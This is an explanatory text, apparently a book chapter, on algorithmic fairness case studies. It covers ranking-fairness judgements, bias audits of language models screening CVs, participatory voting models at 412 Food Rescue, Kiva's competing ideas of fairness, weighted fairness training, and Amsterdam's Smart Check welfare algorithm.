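| WWWWBBBB | 16 of 16 | 1 | $26,000 | $10,000 |
| WBWBWBWB | 10 of 16 | 0.25 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| WWBBBBWW | 8 of 16 | 0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

The last ranking is perfectly fair by ARP and divides the money equally, but does badly on NDKL because White students take both top places. The alternating ranking does much better on NDKL.

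Participants cared most about grades. With four students in each group, they rated a ranking in grade order as fair even when it put one whole group above the other, the worst possible result on both metrics. They also tended to prefer rankings that scored well on NDKL to those that scored well on ARP. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this preference mainly to the NDKL rankings staying closer to grade order, so it isn't good evidence that people judge fairness the way NDKL measures it.

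Race affected some judgements. One set of rankings placed six students from one group above two from the other, in line with their grades. When the six were Black, 92% of participants rated the ranking fair, compared with 70% when they were White. Participants were also generally more accepting of the rankings when grades were between 90 and 100 than when they ranged from 60 to 100.

In their comments, many participants objected to giving a student with lower grades more money. Others accepted that a student's background could justify an adjustment but wanted the committee to explain it. The study may understate support for adjusted rankings, because participants saw that the order departed from the grades but weren't told why. The scenario also made merit look simpler than it is in hiring, where employers have no grade that everyone accepts and a software score for "fit" may itself contain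 the bias that an adjustment is meant to correct.

### Language models that screen applicants

Employers can now use a general language model to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios and conditional statistical parity from the recommendations and the applicants' details. They still need outcome data for equal opportunity and predictive parity, and calibration applies only if the model gives a probability. Auditors can also change the name on a CV and see whether the recommendation changes. As in the loan studies, this attribute-switching test misses bias that works through other features, such as career breaks. The recommendations may also depend on the instructions the model is given, so an audit has to cover the employer's whole set-up as well as the model.

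Audits published in 2025 found biases in different directions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men got lower ones. These differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. When a firm selects few applicants, a three-point gap can be enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler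 tests, no longer worked. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so an employer can't assume either result holds for current models.

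## Food donations and microloans: fairness among several parties

The candidate search at Jobindex affected companies and recruiters as well as job seekers. Many systems serve several parties, and a metric that compares two groups of decision subjects covers only part of what they care about. Suppose volunteers for a charity collect surplus food from shops and drive it to food pantries. If pantries in poor and better-off districts get donations at the same rate, the charity satisfies demographic parity. The metric doesn't account for whether volunteers drive 3 miles per trip or 20, but if long trips make volunteers quit, every pantry gets less food.

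The charity can't solve this by adding volunteers to the comparison as a third group, because pantries receive food and volunteers give up time, so there is no common rate to equalize. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice*, Burke, Voida and colleagues (2020) argue that optimizing a model for one predefined metric is poorly suited to such settings because stakeholders will make competing claims about fairness.

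These claims need not all count equally. Kaya and Bogers stress that job seekers and companies have different stakes. They call it a severe harm when a job seeker loses out on a job because of age or gender, but they don't suggest that a company with a weaker shortlist suffers anything similar.

### Building a model of each stakeholder

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food that will soon expire, a dispatcher chooses an organization to receive it, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer signs up through an app to deliver it. On a busy day one dispatcher handled over 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest organization saves driving, but it also favours recipients in wealthier areas, where donors often are.

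For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity's stakeholders for a year to design an algorithm that recommends recipients. The researchers built a separate model of each participant's preferences and counted the models' rankings as votes on every donation, so participants didn't have to agree on a metric.

There were 23 models: three for the staff who oversee donations, eight for people at recipient organizations, six for donors and six for volunteers. One of the volunteer models belonged to a couple who took part together. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, so employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them.

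The models used eight factors drawn from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, conducted for Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The factors were travel time; the recipient organization's size; the income level, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its neighbourhood; the time since its last donation; the number of donations it had recently received; and the type of food. The researchers left out addresses and types of organization because these might indicate clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers.

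In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary organizations and chose which one should get a donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. For participant $i$, an organization with features $x$ has the value

$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{T} x$$

where $\beta_i$ is the participant's list of weights. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method adds a random error from a normal distribution to each value. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the participant chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

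$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i(x)-\mu_i(y)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose someone gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. An organization with poverty of 0.8 and travel time of 0.6 is worth 1.0, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 is worth 0.4. If $\sigma$ is 1, this person picks the first organization about 66% of the time. The program looks for the weights that best fit all the person's choices.

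In the second session, participants wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the program could update their learned model. In the third session, the 15 people still in the study compared their handwritten rule with their learned model without knowing which was which. The researchers tested both on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model.

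People sometimes expressed different values under the two methods. One staff member's handwritten rule favoured organizations in poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought of daily operations and gave priority to travel time. She chose the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case choices. A high prediction rate therefore doesn't show which model represents a person better.

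### Counting the votes

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the available organizations, and the algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda count. If there are $m$ organizations, the one in position $k$ on a voter's list gets $m-k$ points, and the organization with the most points comes first. Here is an invented example with three voters and three recipients:

| | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
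|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Employee of a recipient organization | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with one vote each | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total with the study's weights | 111 | 108 | 48 |

The three recipients would tie if only first choices counted. When each voter has one vote, the shelter wins under the Borda count because no voter ranks it last.

The last row uses weights from the study. All participants but one thought that a stakeholder's influence should depend on their role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, who have no voter in this example. The nearby pantry gets 2 × 46 points from the staff member and 19 from the volunteer, which puts it just ahead of the shelter, even though two of the three voters prefer the shelter.

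The study split each group's votes evenly among its members, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes, each recipient's or volunteer's had about 3, and each donor's had just under 2.

The dispatcher still makes the final choice. The software lists the twelve organizations with the most points and shows how each stakeholder group ranked them. Nearly all participants wanted a person to stay in charge, partly because dispatchers know things the data don't include, such as who would turn a crate of peaches into pies. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, a theoretical paper about the same project, describes the more ambitious goal of having an algorithm make these decisions automatically.

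### What the votes would have changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 real donations from March to August 2018 and compared its first choices with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organization | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of organizations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
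| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more equally than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32, but random choice doesn't favour poorer areas.

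The algorithm spread donations more evenly and shortened the typical trip, so the dispatchers' habits had not been necessary for efficiency. Lee and colleagues suggest that dispatchers tended to pick organizations they remembered from recent donations. However, the simulation could not show whether the recommended organizations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have signed up for the trips. It excluded only organizations that were closed or didn't take that type of food.

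The Gini index also does not account for how many people each organization feeds. A pantry with 500 clients and an after-school programme with 20 count equally, so a perfectly equal result could leave the pantry's clients with much less food each.

The comparison also can't show what participation added, because the researchers had no benchmark algorithm designed without stakeholders. A programmer who gave some weight to poverty and distance might have achieved similar results. The researchers planned to test the system in the field next.

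### How participants' views changed

The interviews provide the better evidence for participation. Participants said including several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, four of them because they had experienced how hard the decisions were. One volunteer had doubted that an algorithm could be any use here, but trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how well the models performed.

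The staff also discovered that some of them had been favouring mid-sized organizations and others large ones. Some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as short trips, though the staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips. One staff member wondered whether the charity had been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

Seeing other people's models could also reduce trust. One volunteer noticed that the staff, who had the most voting power, gave little weight to the factors she cared about most: poverty, income and food access. She trusted the charity less as a result, but still called the algorithm fair because many people had built it.

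These reactions may be more positive than those of people who only receive the algorithm's decisions. Eight of the original participants left after the first session or two, and most of them did not take part in the later interviews. The researchers who asked the questions had also built the system, and one donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust them, a reason that would not apply to a pantry that had never met them.

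### Kiva's competing ideas of fairness

Every party at 412 Food Rescue could rank the same list of organizations, but the parties at Kiva, a US non-profit that runs an online microlending platform, take part in different ways. Lenders contribute $25 or more towards small loans to borrowers in 79 countries. Outside the United States, local organizations called lending partners find the borrowers and handle the money. By early 2026, Kiva had lent $2.4 billion. Its software recommends loans on the website and by email, and so affects which ones get funded.

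Kiva's partners often pay out a loan before Kiva's lenders have funded it, so the borrower shown on the site may already have the money. If her loan doesn't attract lenders, this may harm the partner and the next person who asks it for a loan. A metric based only on the borrowers shown on the site would not measure the effect on either of them.

In *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams about how they tried to be fair in their work, and identified four ideas of fairness.

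| Idea of fairness | What it asks of Kiva | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | Do the most good, or lose the least money | Borrowers and partners if Kiva maximizes benefit; lenders if it minimizes risk |
| Contract-based | Give people who lack access to credit an equal opportunity | Borrowers |
| Character-based | Let lenders judge who deserves a loan | Lenders |
| Duty-based | Follow rules that respect Kiva's responsibilities | Depends on the rule |

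These ideas conflict in practice. Employees said that the loans with the most impact are often riskier, and a lender who isn't repaid has less to lend to the next borrower. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, since $25 in a safe loan can be repaid and lent again to help several people. Lenders' preferences can also work against equal opportunity. Some refuse to fund beauty salons, for example, and loans in Eastern Europe attract money more slowly than loans in Africa. But if Kiva pushes unpopular loans too hard, lenders may leave, and there will be less money for all borrowers.

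Even the choice of which group to protect depends on whether one compares access to credit worldwide or funding rates on Kiva. About 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women, who have less access to finance than men worldwide. This unequal access is a reason to promote women's loans. But on Kiva, women's loans are more likely to get funded than men's, which is a reason to promote men's.

Telling lenders why a loan appears can influence them without overruling them. Smith and colleagues say people welcome a short pop-up explaining the system's fairness goal, citing interviews from *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), which used Kiva as an example. Lenders can then act on the goal or ignore it.

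### Turning the ideas into indicators

Interviews like these identify general ideas, but *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) points out that designers need further steps to put them into practice. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) attempted one such step with nine Kiva employees from five departments. They held three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions.

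The first session of each workshop covered search results for a new lender, whose preferences Kiva doesn't yet know, and the second covered personalized emails to existing lenders. Participants listed everything that mattered for fairness to a particular party, chose the three most important factors, and discussed how prioritizing each would affect the others. They then described what the search results or email would look like.

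For search results, one participant suggested rotating loans like stalls at a farmers' market, so that each gets a turn in a good position. Another worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders what was fair. For emails, the concern was that lenders would see only the kinds of loan they had funded before. But familiar loans may keep lenders coming back, which helps borrowers too. One participant proposed letting lenders decide at the start whether to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose.

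At the end of the sessions, participants discussed which measures would show full fairness, a midpoint and a failure to achieve fairness for a given party. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues don't report separate indicators for these three levels. They instead sort their proposed indicators by the three kinds of justice that organizational researchers distinguish:

| Kind of justice | Proposed indicators |
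|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrowers' characteristics, such as age and gender; features of their photographs, such as the emotion shown; depth and quality of the information lenders get |
| Procedural | Loans' characteristics, such as category and time remaining; share of users who search for loans instead of relying on recommendations; users' views of the algorithms |
| Distributive | Risk to the lender compared with impact on the borrower; people's feedback on whether outcomes are fair |

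The participants' favourite metrics were lender conversion, which one participant linked to lenders returning, and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded.

These indicators cover aspects of fairness that group metrics leave out, but none comes with a formula or a threshold. The share of people who search for loans could rise because lenders value their freedom to choose or because the recommendations are bad. The indicators can also move in opposite directions. Suppose Kiva lists 100 loans from each of two regions, and lenders fund 90 from the first and 60 from the second. After Kiva promotes the second region, they fund 72 from each. This closes the gap, but six fewer loans get funded overall. A dashboard can display both changes, but employees still have to decide whether the new result is better. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to build such a dashboard,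 and they intend the indicators to start discussions about questions like this.

Employees would conduct this discussion on behalf of everyone else. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and found it difficult to include borrowers because of language, distance and ethical concerns. Employees may misjudge what the other parties want. Several employees worried about overwhelming lenders with information, and one described how Kiva had made its borrower pages collapsible so that lenders first see a short version. NextBillion's *What Happened to the Microfinance Organization Kiva?* (2023) describes a lender with the opposite complaint. After about a decade on the site, she noticed in 2021 that the estimated interest rate a borrower might pay had become harder to find. She is only one of two million lenders, but how much poor borrowers are charged is important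 information on a site meant to help them.

### Weighting metrics during training

One Kiva employee suggested giving each factor a weight, watching the results and adjusting. Machine-learning researchers can build such weights into training itself. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, combine accuracy with eight fairness metrics. Training normally looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the prediction loss $L$, a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Rahman and colleagues subtract a reward for fairness:

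$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{8} w_m R_m(\theta)$$

Each $R_m$ is a ratio between a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one, as in the four-fifths rule, so 1 means parity. The weight $w_m$ sets the importance of each metric, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of fairness as a whole. As written, the formula also rewards ratios above 1, which put the other group at a disadvantage, so a developer should cap them.

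In their medical example, a model uses US survey data to predict who will make ten or more medical visits in a year. Healthcare providers want similar predictions for White and non-White patients who are in similar physical health and who do make ten or more visits. Public health officials want the average predicted probability to be the same for White and non-White people, regardless of how much care they actually use. The table shows the results with $\lambda = 2$.

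| Weight on providers' metric | Weight on officials' metric | Providers' metric | Officials' metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.91 | not reported | 82.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |
| 0 | 1.0 | not reported | 0.96 | 84.6% |

Without a fairness reward, accuracy was about 86.6%. With equal weights, $\lambda w_m$ is 1 for each metric, so a gain of 0.01 in either ratio offsets an extra 0.01 of prediction loss during training.

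Rahman and colleagues describe the compromises in this example as comparatively mild. That is true of accuracy, which changes by less than a percentage point across the three mixed settings, but less so for the providers. When the providers' weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1, their metric drops by 0.15, while the officials' metric rises by only 0.03. The providers' metric falls below the 0.8 threshold in the last mixed setting, while the officials' metric meets it in all three. Equal weights therefore don't give the two parties equal results, and people negotiating over weights would need to see the whole table.

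Rahman and colleagues assigned one metric to each stakeholder from their reading of the literature, without asking any providers, officials or patients, and they call these preferences hypothetical. They also imagined a third party, patient advocacy groups, who would want equal average predictions among people who truly need frequent care. A model trained for this third metric alone scored 0.98 on it, with 86% accuracy, but the consensus experiment included only the providers and the officials. The example shows that the method can produce a range of compromises, but not whether real stakeholders would accept any of them.

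The outcome also favours people who can get care. Someone who is ill but can't afford ten visits counts as having low use, much as the hospital software underestimated the needs of patients on whom the health system had spent less. Neither the providers nor the patient groups could correct this by changing the weights, because both of their metrics include only people who made the visits.

### Minorities and the people who set the weights

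Voting and weighted training can both give a minority little of what it wants. Suppose four of five voters always rank organizations by travel time and the fifth ranks them in the opposite order. The nearest organization then wins every donation, so the fifth voter never gets her first choice despite having 20% of the votes.

When the disagreement is less complete, the Borda count gives a minority more influence. If the four voters put one organization first and another second, the first leads by only four points. The fifth voter can reverse that order by ranking the second organization ten places above the first. With hundreds of recipient organizations to rank, such reversals are possible when the majority ranks two organizations close together and the minority ranks them far apart. But the count uses only positions, so a wide gap may reflect a strong preference or just many organizations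 that happen to fall in between.

In weighted training, a party's influence depends on how its metric interacts with the others. A weight of 0.1 left the officials with a score of 0.92 on their metric and the providers with 0.72 on theirs. A developer could protect weaker parties with a minimum, for example by accepting only models that score at least 0.8 on every party's metric, but someone has to choose the minimum. The teams in the loan study had stronger protection, because each member could veto the result.

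A minority can also be overlooked before anyone votes or trains a model. The medical example divides people into White and non-White, so a model could treat Asian patients well and Black patients badly and still have a good average for non-White patients. At 412 Food Rescue, the clients had no votes. Nearly all participants gave the staff the most influence because the staff know the whole operation. That is a good reason to listen to them about logistics, but a weaker reason to give them 46% of the say on how much poverty should matter. The people who received these weights had also set them, and the researchers chose to average their answers.

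Lee and colleagues think that participants can hardly manipulate the vote, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This seems too optimistic for recipient organizations, whose characteristics change little between donations. One pantry in the study was in an area with a 53% poverty rate, and another was in an area with a 5% rate. An employee of the first would help her own pantry in almost every vote by giving poverty a high weight, whether or not she meant to.

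A more basic objection is that both methods limit what people can ask for. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that collecting individual preferences may get in the way of social and distributive justice. In related work, Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents and the people who helped them enrol their children, and found that the form in which people state their preferences determines how they can participate. A parent who ranks schools can't ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, a volunteer who compares two pantries can't ask the charity to pay for petrol, and a borrower can't use a fairness weight to ask for a lower interest rate.

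## Amsterdam's welfare checks: bias tests and the objections of welfare recipients

In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates advised the city of Amsterdam to abandon an algorithm called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch). The city had been developing it since 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. City staff removed some of the inputs the council had criticized and tried the algorithm on real applicants in 2023, but the city stopped it that November.

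Most of the detailed evidence comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organization, with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city couldn't reproduce all its earlier figures exactly.

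### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank records, summon the applicant, and in some cases visit their home unannounced. An investigation can also delay money that the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

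The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. In its documents, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

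Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over it in 2021.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

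The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps after an application was flagged: one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. A flag therefore didn't lead to an automatic refusal, and the main harm from a wrong flag was an unnecessary investigation.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Investigators might have been too quick to apply it to foreign applicants, which would have introduced label bias.

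### Which wrongful flags to equalize

City staff considered several fairness metrics. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the first version of the model:

| Metric | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
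| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of the metrics and worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. As in the COMPAS dispute, the groups' base rates differed. The figures in the table imply that investigators judged 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data to be investigation-worthy.

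The city chose to equalize the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should bear this burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

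The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city has to check only the people the model flags. For the false positive rate, it would also have to check people the model doesn't flag.

However, the false positive share can be equal across groups even when people who have done nothing wrong face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in another. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 applicants in each group. At the base rates above, 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants have applications that are in order. Their risks of being wrongly flagged are therefore 25% and 19%, but the city's metric would show no difference. The metric also doesn't count correct flags, so the model could send many more people from one group to investigators and still pass.

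### Correcting for nationality

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff reviewed the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts also measured which groups the caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which organizations rarely do before introducing an algorithm.

| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality | Gender |
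|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants | More likely to wrongly flag women |
| First model | 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants; almost twice as likely for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more likely to wrongly flag men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more likely to wrongly flag men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | More likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants | 22% more likely to wrongly flag women |

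The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so they reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with a Western nationality and less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality. For applications that were in order, they did the reverse.

In a common version of the technique, the weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and the label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

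| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 cases, weight 1.25 | 60 cases, weight 0.83 |
| In order | 60 cases, weight 0.83 | 40 cases, weight 1.25 |
| Weighted share investigation-worthy | 50% | 50% |

After weighting, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less by relying on inputs that mainly indicate nationality. The technique removes the original difference whether it was real or came from biased investigations, so nobody has to decide which it was.

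On the test applications, the correction worked for the groups it targeted. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and so were people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

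But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. This is a slight overstatement, since a more informative model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting, however, adds no information about applicants.

The correction also made the model less fair to parents. Full-time parents whose applications were in order were already more likely to be flagged than people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city didn't notice because, as a spokesperson confirmed, its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. To see how reweighting can have this effect, suppose the first model relied heavily on the number of addresses, and non-Western applicants tended to have more of them. After reweighting, addresses predict the label less well, and the model relies more on earlier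 benefits. If parents are more likely to have received benefits before, the model will now flag more parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had written to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this would be hard to detect. His warning was about combinations of attributes, but the parents' case supports his more general point that a bias test covers only the groups someone thought to compare.

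### The live pilot

During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. Sources give different start dates for the pilot, ranging from March to June 2023, but agree that it was over by September.

The disparities returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The model flagged more people for investigation than the city had expected, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

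The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 10% of live applications needed investigating and nothing else had changed, an application scoring 0.56 would have about a 12% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

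The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, and weights that balance a model's errors on one set of applications may not balance them on another. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. If the rates were 33% and 27%, the relative difference would again be 22%, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time. We therefore can't judge how strong the evidence of bias was from the relative difference alone.

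The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but gives no figures for this. Lighthouse Reports had the pilot's results for eight demographic divisions, so its finding that performance got worse has better support.

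The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. In the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' methodology describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a direct comparison. If Lighthouse's account is right, the pilot can't show whether caseworkers would have treated those applicants more fairly.

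### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) gave the city non-binding advice on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups.

City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, they explained the algorithm's purpose, the data and variables it used, the bias analysis so far, and how it would change the work of processing applications. The choice of fairness metric isn't on that list. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop, and took no further part. Two months later, the analysts found the bias against migrants, so the council never advised on the corrected model.

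Some of the council's objections were about things a metric can measure. Members considered it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of risk. The developers removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and reduced the number of inputs. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. Leaving out age satisfies only the fairness criterion called unawareness, so the city still had to compare the model's errors across age groups.

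Other objections would have remained even if every group had the same error rates. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Requiring an equal false positive share doesn't address proportionality, because a model can meet that requirement whether it wrongly flags 2% or 20% of every group.

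One weakness of using the 3% figure against Smart Check is that the system was also supposed to catch honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. In the Algorithm Register, the city used proportionality to argue for the algorithm, saying that better predictions would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. The city was comparing Smart Check with the existing screening, while the council was weighing the use of people's data against the size of the problem. Counting unnecessary investigations could test the city's claim, but it couldn't settle the council's question of how much data a government may use to find a small number of irregular applications.

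The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. Publishing the algorithm in the register partly addressed this objection. But members of the elected city council learned about the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development. Council member Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party felt that officials were informing the city council instead of asking it to vote.

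Much of this came from distrust of the welfare office. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said, "We distrusted it from the start." She agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, the paperwork needed to keep a benefit, and the suspicion recipients faced. They objected to the system's purpose as well as its errors, like the parents in the child welfare workshops who questioned prediction itself. De Zwart proposed reversing the purpose by using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

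People outside the council were also concerned about personal data. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) reports a survey with 331 complete responses and workshops with 30 residents in Amsterdam. Survey respondents considered income data highly sensitive and largely off-limits, and workshop participants rejected predictive systems for law enforcement. But the workshops mostly involved older residents and representatives of youth organizations, and none of the AI systems participants discussed in detail concerned welfare.

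### The officials' defence and the decision to stop

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but the council's advice was specific enough for the developers to act on part of it.

The officials' better argument was that the city had also found bias in caseworkers' decisions, which nobody could correct by changing a set of weights. The city's executive, the mayor and aldermen, defended algorithms in general on similar grounds in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office. They argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than staff, and agreed with the auditors that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Loek Berkers,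 a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, later pointed out that stopping it also meant choosing to return to a biased process.

Seven weeks after that letter, in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. Smart Check was required not to discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this requirement. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning agreed that the team couldn't definitely rule out discrimination, but he and others wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

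Certainty is a very strict standard, because no finite test can prove that a model treats every group fairly. Caseworkers would fail it too. The audit office had urged the executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to require. The executive promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but Groot Wassink made his decision before that discussion was due. A strict standard is still easier to defend for a new system than for an existing one, because a city can decline to introduce an algorithm but can't stop screening applications.

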